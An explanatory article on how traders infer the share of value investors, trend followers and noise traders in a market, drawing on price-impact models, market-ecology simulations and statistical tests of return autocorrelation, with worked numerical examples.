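# Inferring the strategy mix of other traders in a market, and trading on it

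## What kinds of traders are there, and what does it mean to model them?

People and programs in a financial market trade the same asset for different reasons. Some think it is cheap, others expect a recent price rise to continue, and many trade for no reason an outsider could work out. A market's strategy mix is the share of trading capital that follows each kind of strategy at a given time. Nobody publishes the mix, so traders have to infer it from prices, orders and how prices respond to news. Inferring it can be profitable because different kinds of traders respond to the same price move in opposite directions. Someone who knows which kind has the most money behind it can sometimes forecast the next move.

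Under the efficient-market hypothesis, prices stay close to what assets are worth and move mainly on news, so knowing the mix of traders is of little use for forecasting. *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model* (Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt this. Prices swing far more than values seem to, and past trends help to predict future ones in every asset class. These doubts motivate forecasting from the mix of traders, which requires a rule for how orders move prices and a description of who sends which orders.

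### From orders to prices

A limit order book is the set of buy and sell orders in a market that are waiting to trade, each with a price and quantity. An incoming order trades immediately if it meets the price of a waiting order (a market order), and otherwise joins the book (a limit order).

*Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use limit order books, and gives an example of how buying raises a price. The highest waiting buy order is at \$1.50 and the lowest waiting sell order is at \$1.53, so the midpoint is \$1.515. Someone then buys three units, willing to pay up to \$1.55. This uses up the offers at \$1.53 and leaves \$1.54 as the lowest, so the midpoint rises to \$1.52. Buying five units would have raised it to \$1.525.

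The change in price that an order causes is its price impact. Order flow means the buy and sell orders reaching a market, and net order flow is buys minus sells. A single linear rule ties them together:

$$\Delta p = \lambda Q + \text{news}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the change in price over some period, $Q$ is the net order flow, and $\lambda$ is the impact coefficient, which is small in a market where large orders barely move the price. Economists often call it Kyle's lambda, after Albert Kyle's 1985 model. *The price dynamics of common trading strategies* (Farmer and Joshi, 2002) uses a version for the logarithm of the price, and divides by $\lambda$ instead of multiplying. It derives this version from the requirement that two orders in a row should leave the price where a single order of their combined size would have left it. Only an exponential function of order size meets this requirement,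 so the logarithm of the price changes linearly with order size.

Real markets don't meet the requirement that price impact be linear. When an investor splits one big purchase into many pieces, the price moves roughly in proportion to the square root of the total, so buying four times as much doubles the impact. Part of the effect fades once the buying stops. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2025) shows how this can coexist with a roughly linear link between price changes and the net flow of the whole market. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, finds that very small orders also have linear impact. Kurth and colleagues reject the linear rule for daily or shorter periods but keep it for monthly ones. So the linear rule is decent for estimating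 how a crowd moves a price over a month, but bad for estimating the cost of a large order executed within a day.

Researchers disagree about why orders move prices. In Kyle's account, buyers and sellers are on average informed, and the price moves because their orders reveal what they know. In the "order-driven" account, prices move because people trade, whatever their reasons. The two accounts make different predictions when everyone can see a wave of buying coming. A fully expected order contains no new information, so in Kyle's account the price should not move when it arrives. In the order-driven account, the expected buying still pushes the price up, so traders can profit from foreseeing it. Maitrier and Bouchaud think the truth lies between the two but much nearer the order-driven account. They report that the way price changes and order imbalances move together in their data is hard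 to reconcile with a large "fundamental" component in price swings.

### Three demand rules

Models with a few stock types of trader go back at least to Beja and Goldman in 1980. Farmer and Joshi are a convenient source for the types because they study each one alone before combining them. Each type trades against a dealer who fills every order and moves the price according to the linear rule.

A value investor estimates the asset's fundamental value, meaning what it is worth given the income it should pay, and buys below that estimate and sells above it. In the simplest form, with $v$ for the estimate and $p$ for the price, the order is

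$$q_V = a\,(v - p)$$

A trend follower (many practitioners say "momentum trader") ignores value, buys after the price has risen and sells after it has fallen:

$$q_T = b\,(p - p_{\text{previous}})$$

A naive trader's orders reflect neither a sound estimate of value nor a tested rule. The finance literature says "noise trader", and the model treats the order as a random number that averages zero:

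$$q_N = \varepsilon$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ grow with the capital behind each strategy, which is how the strategy mix gets into the arithmetic.

Suppose a share trades at \$100, which is what the value investors think it is worth, and then rises to \$102 on no news. Let $a$ be 30 shares per dollar and $b$ be 50. The value investors sell 60 shares because the price is \$2 above their estimate, and the trend followers buy 100. The naive traders buy 20 or sell 20 with equal probability. Net order flow is therefore +60 or +20 shares. With an impact coefficient of one cent per share, the price next rises by 60 or 20 cents, which averages 40 cents.

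If the capital is swapped, so that $a$ is 50 and $b$ is 30, the same rise from \$100 to \$102 leads to an average *fall* of 40 cents. The two markets look identical to anyone who sees only the last price move. The expected next move is $\lambda(b-a)$ times the last one, so its sign depends on which group has more capital. Trend followers trade in the direction of the last move, which is called positive feedback, while the value investors in this example trade against it, which is called negative feedback.

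A price rise doesn't always make value investors sell. If the price had gone from \$95 to \$97, the rule above would still have had them buy, but 90 shares instead of 150, because it responds to the level of the price and not to the change. Farmer and Joshi's basic rules set the *holding* instead of the order. A value investor who always wants to hold $c(v-p)$ shares sells some after any rise, as long as the estimate of value doesn't change.

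Under the holding rule, value investors do not bring the price to value even if value jumps once and then stays fixed. Their buying raises the price, which shrinks the holding they want, so they sell part of it back. When the ratio of their capital to the market's liquidity is 0.2, the price moves only a sixth of the way to the new value. Under the order rule, prices do track value, but an investor's position can grow without limit. In Farmer and Joshi's more realistic version, investors save on trading costs by entering when the gap between price and value is wide and leaving when it has nearly closed. Such an investor might not trade at all during the move from \$100 to \$102.

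Models of trend followers also need a correction. Kurth and colleagues make trend followers' demand level off when the trend is strong, because traders have limited budgets and appetite for risk.

The naive category mostly holds traders who don't fit the other categories. Kurth and colleagues use it for all traders whose strategies are uncorrelated with value and trend. *Co-existence of Trend and Value in Financial Markets* (Majewski, Ciliberti and Bouchaud, 2018) also includes people who trade on a different horizon from the months its model covers. Some of these traders may be excellent, and "naive" means only that the model cannot predict them.

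The three types are a simplification, because real traders blend them. Farmer and Joshi say the strategies they model are only a few of those in use, and that one strategy can follow trends on some timescales and not on others. Farmer's 1998 preprint, *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, has a section on value investing that also uses past prices. Still, researchers keep using the three types, as Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer do in the toy market of *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020). One reason is that three types are few enough to estimate. Another is that, as Kurth and colleagues read the evidence, value investors and trend followers account for a large share of the imbalances between buying and selling.

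### One rival or a crowd

Opponent modelling means building a model of other agents from their behaviour to choose a better action. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines such a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may be the agent's next action, which the modeller plans around, or a class of behaviour such as "aggressive", for which the modeller can use a response prepared in advance. The word "opponent" is left over from early work on games like chess. Fictitious play, one of the oldest versions, dates from 1951 and has each player assume that the other will keep choosing each move as often as they have so far.

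Poker is the standard case of modelling one identified rival. A player can follow a Nash equilibrium strategy, from which neither side gains by deviating alone. In two-player poker this is safe against any opponent, but it wins less than it could against a weak one. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program that receives a record of every earlier hand against the current opponent, since a session can run to hundreds or thousands of hands. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the standard unit of betting) from a pool of weak opponents. A similar program without that record, which had trained only against strong versions of itself, won about 0.5. The weak opponents followed hand-written rules and never adapted, so the result applies only to opponents whose strategy is fixed.

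Exchanges strip the names from orders, so an ordinary participant cannot build a lasting record of each rival. *Painting the market* (Backhouse, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an order book in which every participant sees every message at once, but no message carries a name. Ten purchases in a row could come from ten buyers or one. Order classifiers try to infer the type of trader from the traces an order leaves.

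The remaining option is to model the population. *The Stock Market as a Game* (Engle, 2008), a slight but early essay proposing this for stocks, gives an invented example in which a quarter of participants buy only blue-chip stocks for their dividends, and bears, bulls and risk takers each make up another quarter. Knowing these proportions would be some help in predicting the market, even without knowing which participant is which.

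Farmer and Joshi give a mathematical reason why this can work. Suppose many value investors disagree about what a share is worth, but each follows a linear rule like the one above. Their combined orders then equal those of a single value investor with their total capital and the capital-weighted average of their estimates. If they follow threshold rules instead, two crowds with the same average estimate can trade quite differently, and more disagreement makes prices more volatile. Population models that replace a crowd with its average miss these effects.

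Work on games has produced a close parallel. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a single opponent as a mixture of styles from a library, with unknown weights $\pi_m$:

$$\Pr(\text{observation}) = \sum_m \pi_m \Pr(\text{observation} \mid \text{style } m)$$

Their method finds the weights that make the recorded games most likely. If $\pi_m$ is the share of orders that come from traders of type $m$, the formula describes an anonymous stream of orders, but not price changes, which come from everyone's orders added together. When the opponent was a mixture of library styles, the method soon gave up less than one percent of what a player with an uninformative model gave up. When the opponent's play was outside the library, it did no better than the uninformative model. A library of three trader types could fail in the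 same way.

### Why being small helps

In two-player poker, an exploited rival may notice and change strategy. A trader whose orders are tiny relative to the market mostly avoids this problem, because nobody reacts to orders too small to move the price. The trader can therefore treat the market as a forecasting problem rather than a game.

The profit from a good forecast is limited because trading on it moves the price. In the trend-heavy market above, the expected next move is a rise of 40 cents. A trader who buys one share just ahead of the crowd pushes the price up by a cent, sells after the crowd has bought, and keeps 39 cents on average before fees and the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). A trader who buys 40 shares on the same forecast pushes the price up by the full 40 cents and keeps nothing, even ignoring how the crowd would respond to that push.

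Farmer and Joshi found the same kind of opportunity in a less artificial setting. They simulated 1,200 value investors and 1,200 trend followers, all with thresholds, and balanced the two groups so that on average one day's price change did not predict the next, and a simple statistical test would have found nothing to trade on. But the groups became active at different times, and price moves tended to continue when trend followers dominated trading and reverse when value investors did. A trader who could tell which group was about to become active could have forecast whether moves were likely to continue or reverse. Farmer and Joshi did not try to make such a forecast, and they warn that a rule for making one is hard to find from prices alone without knowing the process that generates them.

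## How does the mix of traders decide which strategy earns money?

A value investor makes money when other traders have pushed a price away from value. More naive trading creates more of these opportunities, while competition from other value investors reduces the profit each one can make. The return to a strategy therefore depends on how much capital follows it and how much follows its rivals. Ecologists call the same effect in animal populations density dependence.

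In the toy market of *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer treat each trading strategy as a species and the wealth invested in it as the size of its population.

### A toy market, step by step

The market has two assets. One is a bond that pays 1% a year and whose price never changes. The other is a stock in fixed supply whose dividend grows unevenly. A good surprise in the dividend makes further good surprises slightly more likely. Three strategies divide their money between the two assets.

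1. Each strategy forms a signal $\phi$. Value investors estimate the stock's value from past dividends and compare it with the price. Trend followers look at the last two prices, and their signal is positive if the price rose. Naive traders use the value investors' estimate multiplied by a random error, which takes about six years to fade by half.
2. Each strategy turns its signal into the number of shares it wants to hold, given its wealth $W$ and the price $p$:

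$$\frac{W L}{p}\left(\tanh(c\,\phi)+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

3. The market clears. A search routine looks for the price at which the desired holdings add up to the fixed supply.
4. Each strategy's wealth grows or shrinks with its return $\pi$, so that tomorrow's wealth is $(1+f\pi)W$. With $f=1$ a strategy simply keeps its gains and losses. A higher $f$ means that outside investors also move money towards whatever has done well.

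The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so each strategy's target position is limited. The constant $c$ sets how sharply a strategy reacts to its signal, and $L$ sets how much it can borrow.

Step 3 replaces the linear price-impact rule with market clearing. The effect of buying 100 shares on the price then depends on how much the other traders would sell at a slightly higher price, and therefore on the mix of traders. Under the linear rule, the purchase moves the price by the same amount whoever else is in the market. Scholl and colleagues say this is why the linear rule suppresses density dependence.

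Two modelling choices affect how far the results carry over to real markets. The naive traders act on a sensible estimate of value plus an error, and they lean slightly towards buying when the stock is cheap, so they are less naive than pure noise traders. The value investors have a borrowing limit of eight, while the other strategies have a limit of one, so a dollar in value investing has more buying power than a dollar in any other strategy.

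### Where each strategy earns the most

Average returns were measured over a long run of the market at each possible mix, with step 4 switched off so that each strategy's share of total wealth stayed constant. Each strategy earned more than the others where its own share was small. With naive investors' share held at 42%, value investors and trend followers each earned steadily lower returns as their own share grew.

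Value investors' returns rise strongly with the wealth of naive traders, while trend followers' returns hardly respond to it. Trend followers profit because dividend surprises tend to repeat and value investors' estimates ignore this. Prices therefore follow a pattern that trend followers can detect without knowing anything about dividends. Once trend followers hold about 40% of all wealth, their own trading has removed the link between one day's return and the next.

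More trend-following wealth also makes the returns of both value investors and trend followers more volatile. When trend followers hold most of the money, prices become unstable and no strategy consistently earns the highest returns. Scholl and colleagues do not think such a market is realistic, except perhaps in rare and extreme conditions.

All three strategies earn the same return, about 2.05% a year, at a balance point near the middle of the map. Naive traders hold 42% of wealth there, value investors about a third and trend followers a little under a quarter. Simply holding the stock earns 2%, a difference too small for any investor to detect statistically. So a trader who knew the exact mix at this point would gain very little by switching strategy.

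The risks differ at the balance point, though. Naive traders' returns have a volatility of 4.07% a year, compared with 4.62% for trend followers, 6.76% for value investors and 9.09% for holding the stock. The ratio of return to volatility is highest for naive traders, at 0.50, followed by 0.44 for trend followers, 0.31 for value investors and 0.22 for the stock.

With reinvestment switched back on, a strategy that earns more grows, which reduces its advantage, so on average the mix drifts towards the balance point. Individual runs vary widely, though. After 200 simulated years, the wealth shares were often more than 20% away from balance, because returns are so noisy that a better strategy's advantage takes centuries to show. Since the mix keeps shifting, knowing it can be useful for long periods.

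Over a single 200-year run, the three strategies' shares of wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in the stock's volatility but only 33% of the variation in its mispricing, the gap between price and value. Volatility was highest when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were rich. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the authors fitted and checked the relationship on the same run and knew every strategy's wealth exactly.

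### Who gains when a rival's wealth grows

Ecologists use a community matrix to record how a change in one species' numbers affects the growth of another. The market version has an entry for each pair of strategies,

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial w_j}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the average return of strategy $i$ and $w_j$ is the share of wealth behind strategy $j$. Near the balance point, Scholl and colleagues estimate these entries:

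| Whose return changes | Naive wealth grows | Value wealth grows | Trend wealth grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive traders | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| Value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
| Trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |

The 26.6% means that one extra percentage point of naive wealth raises value investors' return by about 0.27 percentage points. The diagonal entries are all negative because each strategy earns a lower return as it grows, an effect called crowding. Crowding lowers returns about twenty times as much for trend followers as for naive traders, whose orders are mostly random and depend less on the price.

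All the other entries are positive, so each strategy benefits when either of its rivals grows. This surprised the authors at first. They reason that the balance point has almost no profit opportunities left, so moving any strategy away from it creates some for the other two.

The 11.1% is consistent with the finding that trend followers' returns hardly respond to naive wealth, because the map keeps total wealth fixed, so naive traders can gain wealth only if another group loses it. If one percentage point of wealth moves from value investors to naive traders, trend followers gain 0.11 points of return from the increase in naive wealth and lose 0.15 from the decrease in value investors' wealth, so their return barely changes. Value investors gain 0.27 points from the increase in naive wealth and another 0.11 from having less competition.

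The matrix changes with the mix. Scholl and colleagues recomputed it for a market where value investors hold 55% of wealth, naive traders 26% and trend followers 19%. In that market, growth in trend-following wealth lowers value investors' return (an entry of −1.89%), while growth in value wealth still raises trend followers' return (+6.87%). In ecologists' terms, trend followers have become predators and value investors their prey. News that money is pouring into trend following is therefore good for a value investor near the balance point but bad in the value-heavy market, so the investor needs to estimate the current mix as well as the direction of the flow.

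Another way to find out which strategies profit from which others is to remove one and see whose returns drop. At the balance point this gives a simple food chain, in which value investors profit from naive traders and trend followers profit from value investors. If trend followers hold 80% of wealth, value investors 15% and naive traders 5%, naive traders profit from the volatility that trend followers generate, so the chain becomes a circle.

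Few people have estimated how the mix of traders affects each strategy's profits in a real market, because doing so directly requires records of who traded with whom. *Towards Evology* (Vié and Farmer, 2023) goes part of the way by calibrating a market-ecology model to US stocks and mutual funds. An investor can use the model to test a strategy against simulated rivals whose trades the strategy affects.

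### The market's rules can reverse the ranking

Which strategy earns money also depends on how the market sets prices and how fresh the traders' information is. *Market Ecologies* (Jackson and Ladley, 2016) simulates a market with value investors, who know the asset's true value, and up to 24 technical strategies, which trade only on past prices. Half of the technical strategies follow trends using common rules such as moving averages, and the other half are contrarian, doing the exact opposite. The paper simulates all 16.8 million combinations a thousand times each, with traders split equally among the strategies present.

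They then varied which prices technical traders use to choose whether to buy or sell. In one version, the traders use prices up to yesterday's. In the other, they update their choice as the auctioneer (who looks for the price that balances supply and demand) quotes each possible price for today. The table gives average yearly profits per trader in the model's own units, with the five-day moving-average rule representing the technical strategies.

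| | Yesterday's prices | Live prices |
|---|---|---|
| Value investors | 122.28 | 4.95 |
| Trend followers | 15.05 | −5.39 |
| Contrarians | −51.04 | 3.42 |

With old prices, value investors and trend followers make money at the contrarians' expense. With live prices, contrarians profit, trend followers lose, and the amounts are much smaller. The signs of the interactions between strategies also change. Adding moving-average trend followers costs value investors 36.38 with old prices but earns them 0.73 with live prices.

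In Jackson and Ladley's explanation, a price moves away from value one day, and value investors trade the next day to correct it. Contrarians working from old prices also bet against the first day's move without allowing for that correction, so together the two groups push the price past value. Contrarians who see the current price avoid this mistake, but they trade much like value investors and compete with them.

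Value investors probably made big profits in the first version partly because they were scarce. An average combination contains about twelve technical strategies, so value investors are usually about one trader in thirteen, and the map above suggests that they should do best at about that share.

The trend followers in the map also decide from prices before today's, and some of their success may come from that. The two models disagree about volatility. In the toy market, trend-following wealth raises it, but in Jackson and Ladley's old-price market, trend followers reduce it, by about 17% for the five-day moving-average rule, because they offset the overshooting. When Jackson and Ladley's trend followers use live prices, they raise it.

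A trader who has worked out the mix also needs to know how much orders move prices, because that affects which strategy earns money. In a simulation in *Market impact shapes competitive advantage of investment strategies in financial markets* (Xu and Zhong, 2022), trend following came to dominate when orders barely moved prices and traders tolerated little risk. When orders moved prices a lot, trend following shared dominance with strategies that bet against trends.

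### Technical trading as a prisoner's dilemma

In the cases so far, a strategy loses its advantage as it grows, which limits its spread. Joshi, Parker and Bedau, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, describe a market where this limit fails. They used the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, a simulation in which each trader has 100 forecasting rules, favours those that have predicted accurately, and periodically replaces the worst.

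Some of the rules are fundamental, and compare the price with the stock's value. Others are technical, and ask for instance whether the price is above its average over the last 20 periods. Joshi and colleagues let some traders use both kinds and restricted others to fundamental rules. They put one trader among 25 others, ran the market for 300,000 periods, and averaged the lone trader's final wealth over 45 runs. The results, in tens of thousands of units of money, were these:

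| | The others use technical rules | The others do not |
|---|---|---|
| The trader uses technical rules | 113 | 154 |
| The trader does not | 97 | 137 |

The trader ends up richer with technical rules whether the others use them (113 against 97) or not (154 against 137). So everyone adopts them and finishes with 113, when they could all have had 137 if nobody had used them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off.

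Dividends in this market are persistent, so prices have trends that fundamental rules miss. One technical trader can exploit these trends without disturbing them. When many do, their buying makes their own forecasts of a rise come true for a while, and bubbles and crashes follow. The variability of prices roughly doubles, their correlation with fundamental value drops to about a third of its previous level, and everyone's forecasts get worse.

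Joshi and colleagues also considered the explanation that technical traders exploit the patterns until they disappear, making the market more efficient. They found this hard to reconcile with the bubbles and crashes.

Technical traders in the Santa Fe market don't lose their edge as the trend followers in the toy market do, probably in part because "technical" covers a broader range of rules. A trend follower in the toy market always buys after a rise, while a technical rule in the Santa Fe market can forecast either a continuation or a reversal, and the trader drops it if it stops working. The Santa Fe traders also keep their fundamental rules, so adding technical ones mostly gives them more information.

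A trader who infers the strategy mix from past prices is a technical trader by this definition. In this simulation, each trader still has reason to do so when everyone else does, but the profit disappears. The result depends on how often traders revise their rules. The simulation used a fixed rate of once every 100 periods, and earlier work had found heavy technical trading only near that rate.

### Do naive traders lose their money and vanish?

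Much of the profit in these models comes directly or indirectly from naive traders, so it matters whether they stay in the market. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from value must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually leave. If he was right, the naive traders' share of the market should shrink towards zero, and the value investors' profits should shrink too.

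*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, 1990) argues that naive traders make a stock riskier to hold because their opinions shift unpredictably. Someone who buys the stock when it is cheap may have to sell it when it is even cheaper, which discourages risk-averse rational traders from correcting the price. Naive traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset, and can earn a higher average return than rational traders because they bear more risk, including risk they created themselves.

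Simulations don't settle the question. *Price Variations in a Stock Market With Many Agents* discusses the De Long argument, but in its own simulation the value traders made an average of 187 units from price changes and the naive traders lost 35. The naive traders made about 4,100 trades each and the value traders about 80. These results support the first half of Friedman's argument, that naive traders lose money. They give less support to the second half, that the losses drive those traders out of the market, because both groups also received dividends. The naive traders collected 72 units each, enough to cover their losses, though the paper acknowledges that its dividend rate is somewhat arbitrary.

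In *Speculative bubbles and fat tail phenomena in a heterogeneous agent model*, value investors die out under some settings and trend followers replace them. Noise traders survive too, but this is an assumption, since the model sets their share at 30% from the start. Scholl and colleagues' naive traders hold the largest share of wealth at the balance point and earn as much as anybody else. Their orders follow a reasonable estimate of value with an error attached, so they are more sensible than the traders Friedman was talking about, whose mistakes lose them more money.

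Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, reduces the dispute to a few lines of algebra. Let $x$ be the share of disciplined traders, and $1-x$ the share of "boundedly rational" ones, a group in which Zhang includes trend followers. Their rates of growth are

$$\pi_R = a + b(1-x) - \kappa_R, \qquad \pi_N = c + d\,x - \kappa_N$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are baseline returns, and $\kappa_R$ and $\kappa_N$ are each group's costs. The term with $b$ is what disciplined traders earn from the others' mistakes. The term with $d$ is what the others gain from having disciplined traders around, who supply liquidity and keep prices near value. Setting the two rates equal gives the share at which neither group outgrows the other:

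$$x^* = \frac{(a+b-c)-(\kappa_R-\kappa_N)}{b+d}$$

In Zhang's example, $a=c=1$, $b=1$, $d=0.6$, and disciplined trading costs 0.4 more than the alternative. Then $x^*$ is 0.375, and the market settles with 62.5% of traders in the less rational group from any starting mix. If technology removed the cost difference, that group would still make up 37.5% of traders. Friedman's outcome requires disciplined trading to be cheaper than the alternative by at least 0.6.

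If $b+d$ is negative, meaning that on balance the groups harm each other, the same $x^*$ becomes a tipping point. A market that starts above it ends up with only disciplined traders, and one that starts below it ends up with none. Zhang suggests that crowding among traders with similar data and models could push a real market into this state. The model has no prices and Zhang assumes the signs of $b$ and $d$, so it can only show what the answer depends on.

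Friedman's argument also works best with a fixed pool of money. Naive traders have salaries, and new ones keep arriving, so their share of trading can hold steady even while each of them loses. Strategies also spread by word of mouth. Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023) model how investment ideas pass from one investor to another and ask which styles survive. A losing style may survive if it is good at attracting new followers.

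## What can past prices reveal about who dominates the market?

Past prices are the easiest evidence to get about who is trading. But the usual summaries of them, such as volatility or the frequency of large losses, can be identical in a market full of trend followers and in a market full of contrarians, who bet against the last price move. The order of the rises and falls differs between the two markets, but so slightly that a trader may need a year or more of daily prices to detect it.

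Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows this with a one-line model:

$$r_t = \beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the return, the proportional change in price over period $t$, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. The news $\eta_t$ is random, as likely to be good as bad, and has a typical size $s$. The feedback $\beta$ is how far the crowd's reaction to the last move pushes the price. Each trend follower buys one unit after a rise and sells one after a fall, and each contrarian does the opposite. So $\beta$ equals the number of trend followers minus the number of contrarians, all multiplied by the price-impact coefficient.

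Aldridge focuses on crypto exchanges where a formula sets the price, but the argument applies to any market where price impact is linear. The main simplifying assumption is that the crowd reacts to the direction of the last price move but not its size.

### Two markets that look the same

A market with only trend followers has the same distribution of returns as one with only contrarians, in equal number. With trend followers, the return is news plus $\beta$ after a rise and news minus $\beta$ after a fall. With contrarians, the signs are reversed. Rises and falls are equally common in both markets, so half the returns in each are news plus $\beta$ and half are news minus $\beta$. You therefore need the order of the returns to tell the markets apart.

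Any statistic that ignores the order of returns is therefore the same in both markets. The variance of returns is $\beta^2+s^2$ in each, and losses beyond any given size are equally frequent. Turnover is also the same, because everyone trades one unit per period. Farmer and Joshi had similarly found that trend-following and contrarian rules both amplify the noise in prices. The simulated markets described earlier give conflicting results on whether trend followers raise volatility, which is another reason not to rely on volatility to tell which strategy dominates.

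The order of returns does differ. If news follows a normal distribution, a fall is followed by another fall with probability $\Phi(\beta/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A run of falls lasts $1/(1-\Phi(\beta/s))$ periods on average. When feedback is as large as the news scale, these runs average 6.3 periods in the trend followers' market and 1.19 in the contrarians'. The ratio of these averages grows without limit as feedback grows.

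Trend followers' own losses are also a poor guide to who dominates the market. Aldridge considers a trend follower who can be fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and who moves down one step after every fall. This trader's serious losses can never last more than two periods in a row, because by then the trader is out of the market. Meanwhile, selling by trend followers as a group makes the market's falls last longer.

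### Statistics that keep the order

Three simple statistics reveal the sign of $\beta$. One is the autocorrelation of returns, the correlation between one return and the next. In the model, the covariance between successive returns is $\beta$ times the average size of a return, so the autocorrelation is positive when trend followers dominate and negative when contrarians do.

Another is the variance ratio, which Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, turned into a formal test. It compares the variance of returns over $q$ periods with $q$ times the variance over one period:

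$$VR(q)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_t+\dots+r_{t-q+1})}{q\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t)} = 1+2\sum_{m=1}^{q-1}\Big(1-\frac{m}{q}\Big)\rho(m)$$

Here $\rho(m)$ is the correlation between returns $m$ periods apart. If returns are uncorrelated, variance grows in proportion to time and the ratio is 1. Trend following makes successive moves add up, so prices travel further over long periods than their daily moves suggest, and the ratio exceeds 1. Contrarian trading makes moves cancel, which pushes the ratio below 1. For two periods, the ratio is $1 + \rho(1)$.

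The third statistic is the share of periods in which the return has the same sign as the one before. In the model this share is $\Phi(\beta/s)$. The model's formulas give these values for strong and weak feedback:

| | $\beta=+s$ | $\beta=-s$ | $\beta=+0.1s$ | $\beta=-0.1s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility, in units of $s$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Average run of falls, in periods | 6.3 | 1.19 | 2.17 | 1.85 |
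| Share of signs that repeat | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Autocorrelation | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Two-period variance ratio | 1.58 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

Real volatility changes over time, which can cause false alarms in the simplest version of the variance-ratio test. Portnaya (2026), in *The Bounce Has No Direction*, simulated prices with calm and turbulent periods but no predictable direction. The simple test gave false alarms in 10 to 12% of runs, although it was set to give them in 5%. Lo and MacKinlay's version, which allows for changing volatility, stayed close to 5%.

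### How many observations it takes

The sign of the feedback is easy to read when feedback is as strong as news, but real feedback is much weaker. Aldridge proves two bounds on the number of observations $n$ that a trader needs to tell $+\beta$ from $-\beta$ with an error probability of at most $\delta$. They hold for normally distributed news and feedback no larger than the news scale. Counting repeated signs is certain to be enough if

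$$n \ge 9\left(\frac{s}{\beta}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and no method of any kind can succeed unless

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{\beta}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}.$$

For feedback of a tenth of the news scale and an error of 5%, the bounds for shares are about 2,700 trading days (nearly eleven years) and 80 trading days (four months).

The range is wide because the constants were chosen to make the proofs work. A normal approximation suggests that a test that counts signs needs about 425 days. A test that also uses the size of each move needs about 270. Under both bounds, halving the feedback quadruples the days needed.

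Portnaya's simulations had similar results for the variance-ratio test. When returns had an autocorrelation of 0.10, a five-day variance ratio detected it in 38% of runs with 512 observations and 94% of runs with 2,048.

### A worked example

Suppose an asset has a daily news scale of 3%, close to Bitcoin's daily volatility. A trader believes the feedback is either +0.3%, because trend followers dominate, or −0.3%, because contrarians do, and initially considers the two equally likely.

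Signs repeat with probability 0.54 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Each repeat therefore multiplies the odds in favour of trend followers by 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17, and each flip divides them by the same number. Only the difference between the two counts matters:

$$\text{odds} = 1.17^{\,(\text{repeats}-\text{flips})}$$

Six rises in a row contain five repeats. They raise the odds to about 2.2 to 1, or a posterior probability (the probability given the evidence) of 0.69. On these assumptions, the trader should still give contrarians nearly a one in three chance, even after a run that many people would call an obvious trend.

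Reaching a probability of 0.95 requires nineteen more repeats than flips. If trend followers do dominate, repeats outnumber flips by about eight in every hundred days, so this lead takes about 240 days to build up on average. This is fewer than the 425 days above because a trader who can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs fewer days on average than one who fixes the number in advance.

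The trader can also use the size of each move. In the model, a return of $r$ in the same direction as the previous one multiplies the odds by $e^{2\beta r/s^2}$. After a rise, a further rise of 3% multiplies them by 1.22, and a rise of 0.5% by only 1.03. Using size gives an answer sooner if news is normally distributed. But real markets have crashes far larger than a normal distribution predicts, and a single one could outweigh months of other evidence. Counting signs is slower but limits the effect of any one day.

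A bigger problem with the even prior is that it leaves out the possibility that neither group dominates. Suppose the trader instead gives a third of the probability to each of trend followers, contrarians and no net feedback. After about 240 days with a lead of nineteen repeats, the probability that trend followers dominate is 0.66 instead of 0.95, and the probability of no net feedback is 0.31. A fair coin produces a lead that large too often for the trader to dismiss the possibility of no net feedback.

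### Other things that leave the same mark

Negative feedback is only a stand-in for value investing. Aldridge's contrarians sell after every rise, while value investors may keep buying until the price reaches their estimate. Value investors can even create trends. Suppose their orders close a fraction $k$ of the gap between price and value each day, value moves randomly with daily variance $\sigma_v^2$, and naive orders move the price with daily variance $\sigma_n^2$. The correlation between one day's price change and the next then has the sign of

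$$(1-k)\,\sigma_v^2-\sigma_n^2$$

If naive orders cause most of the price movement, value investors undo them and prices reverse. If changes in value cause most of it, value investors push the price towards its new value over several days, and prices trend. For example, if $k$ is 0.1, value moves by 1% a day and naive orders move the price by 0.5% a day, the autocorrelation is about +0.11. That is more than the trend followers in the worked example produce, even though this market has none.

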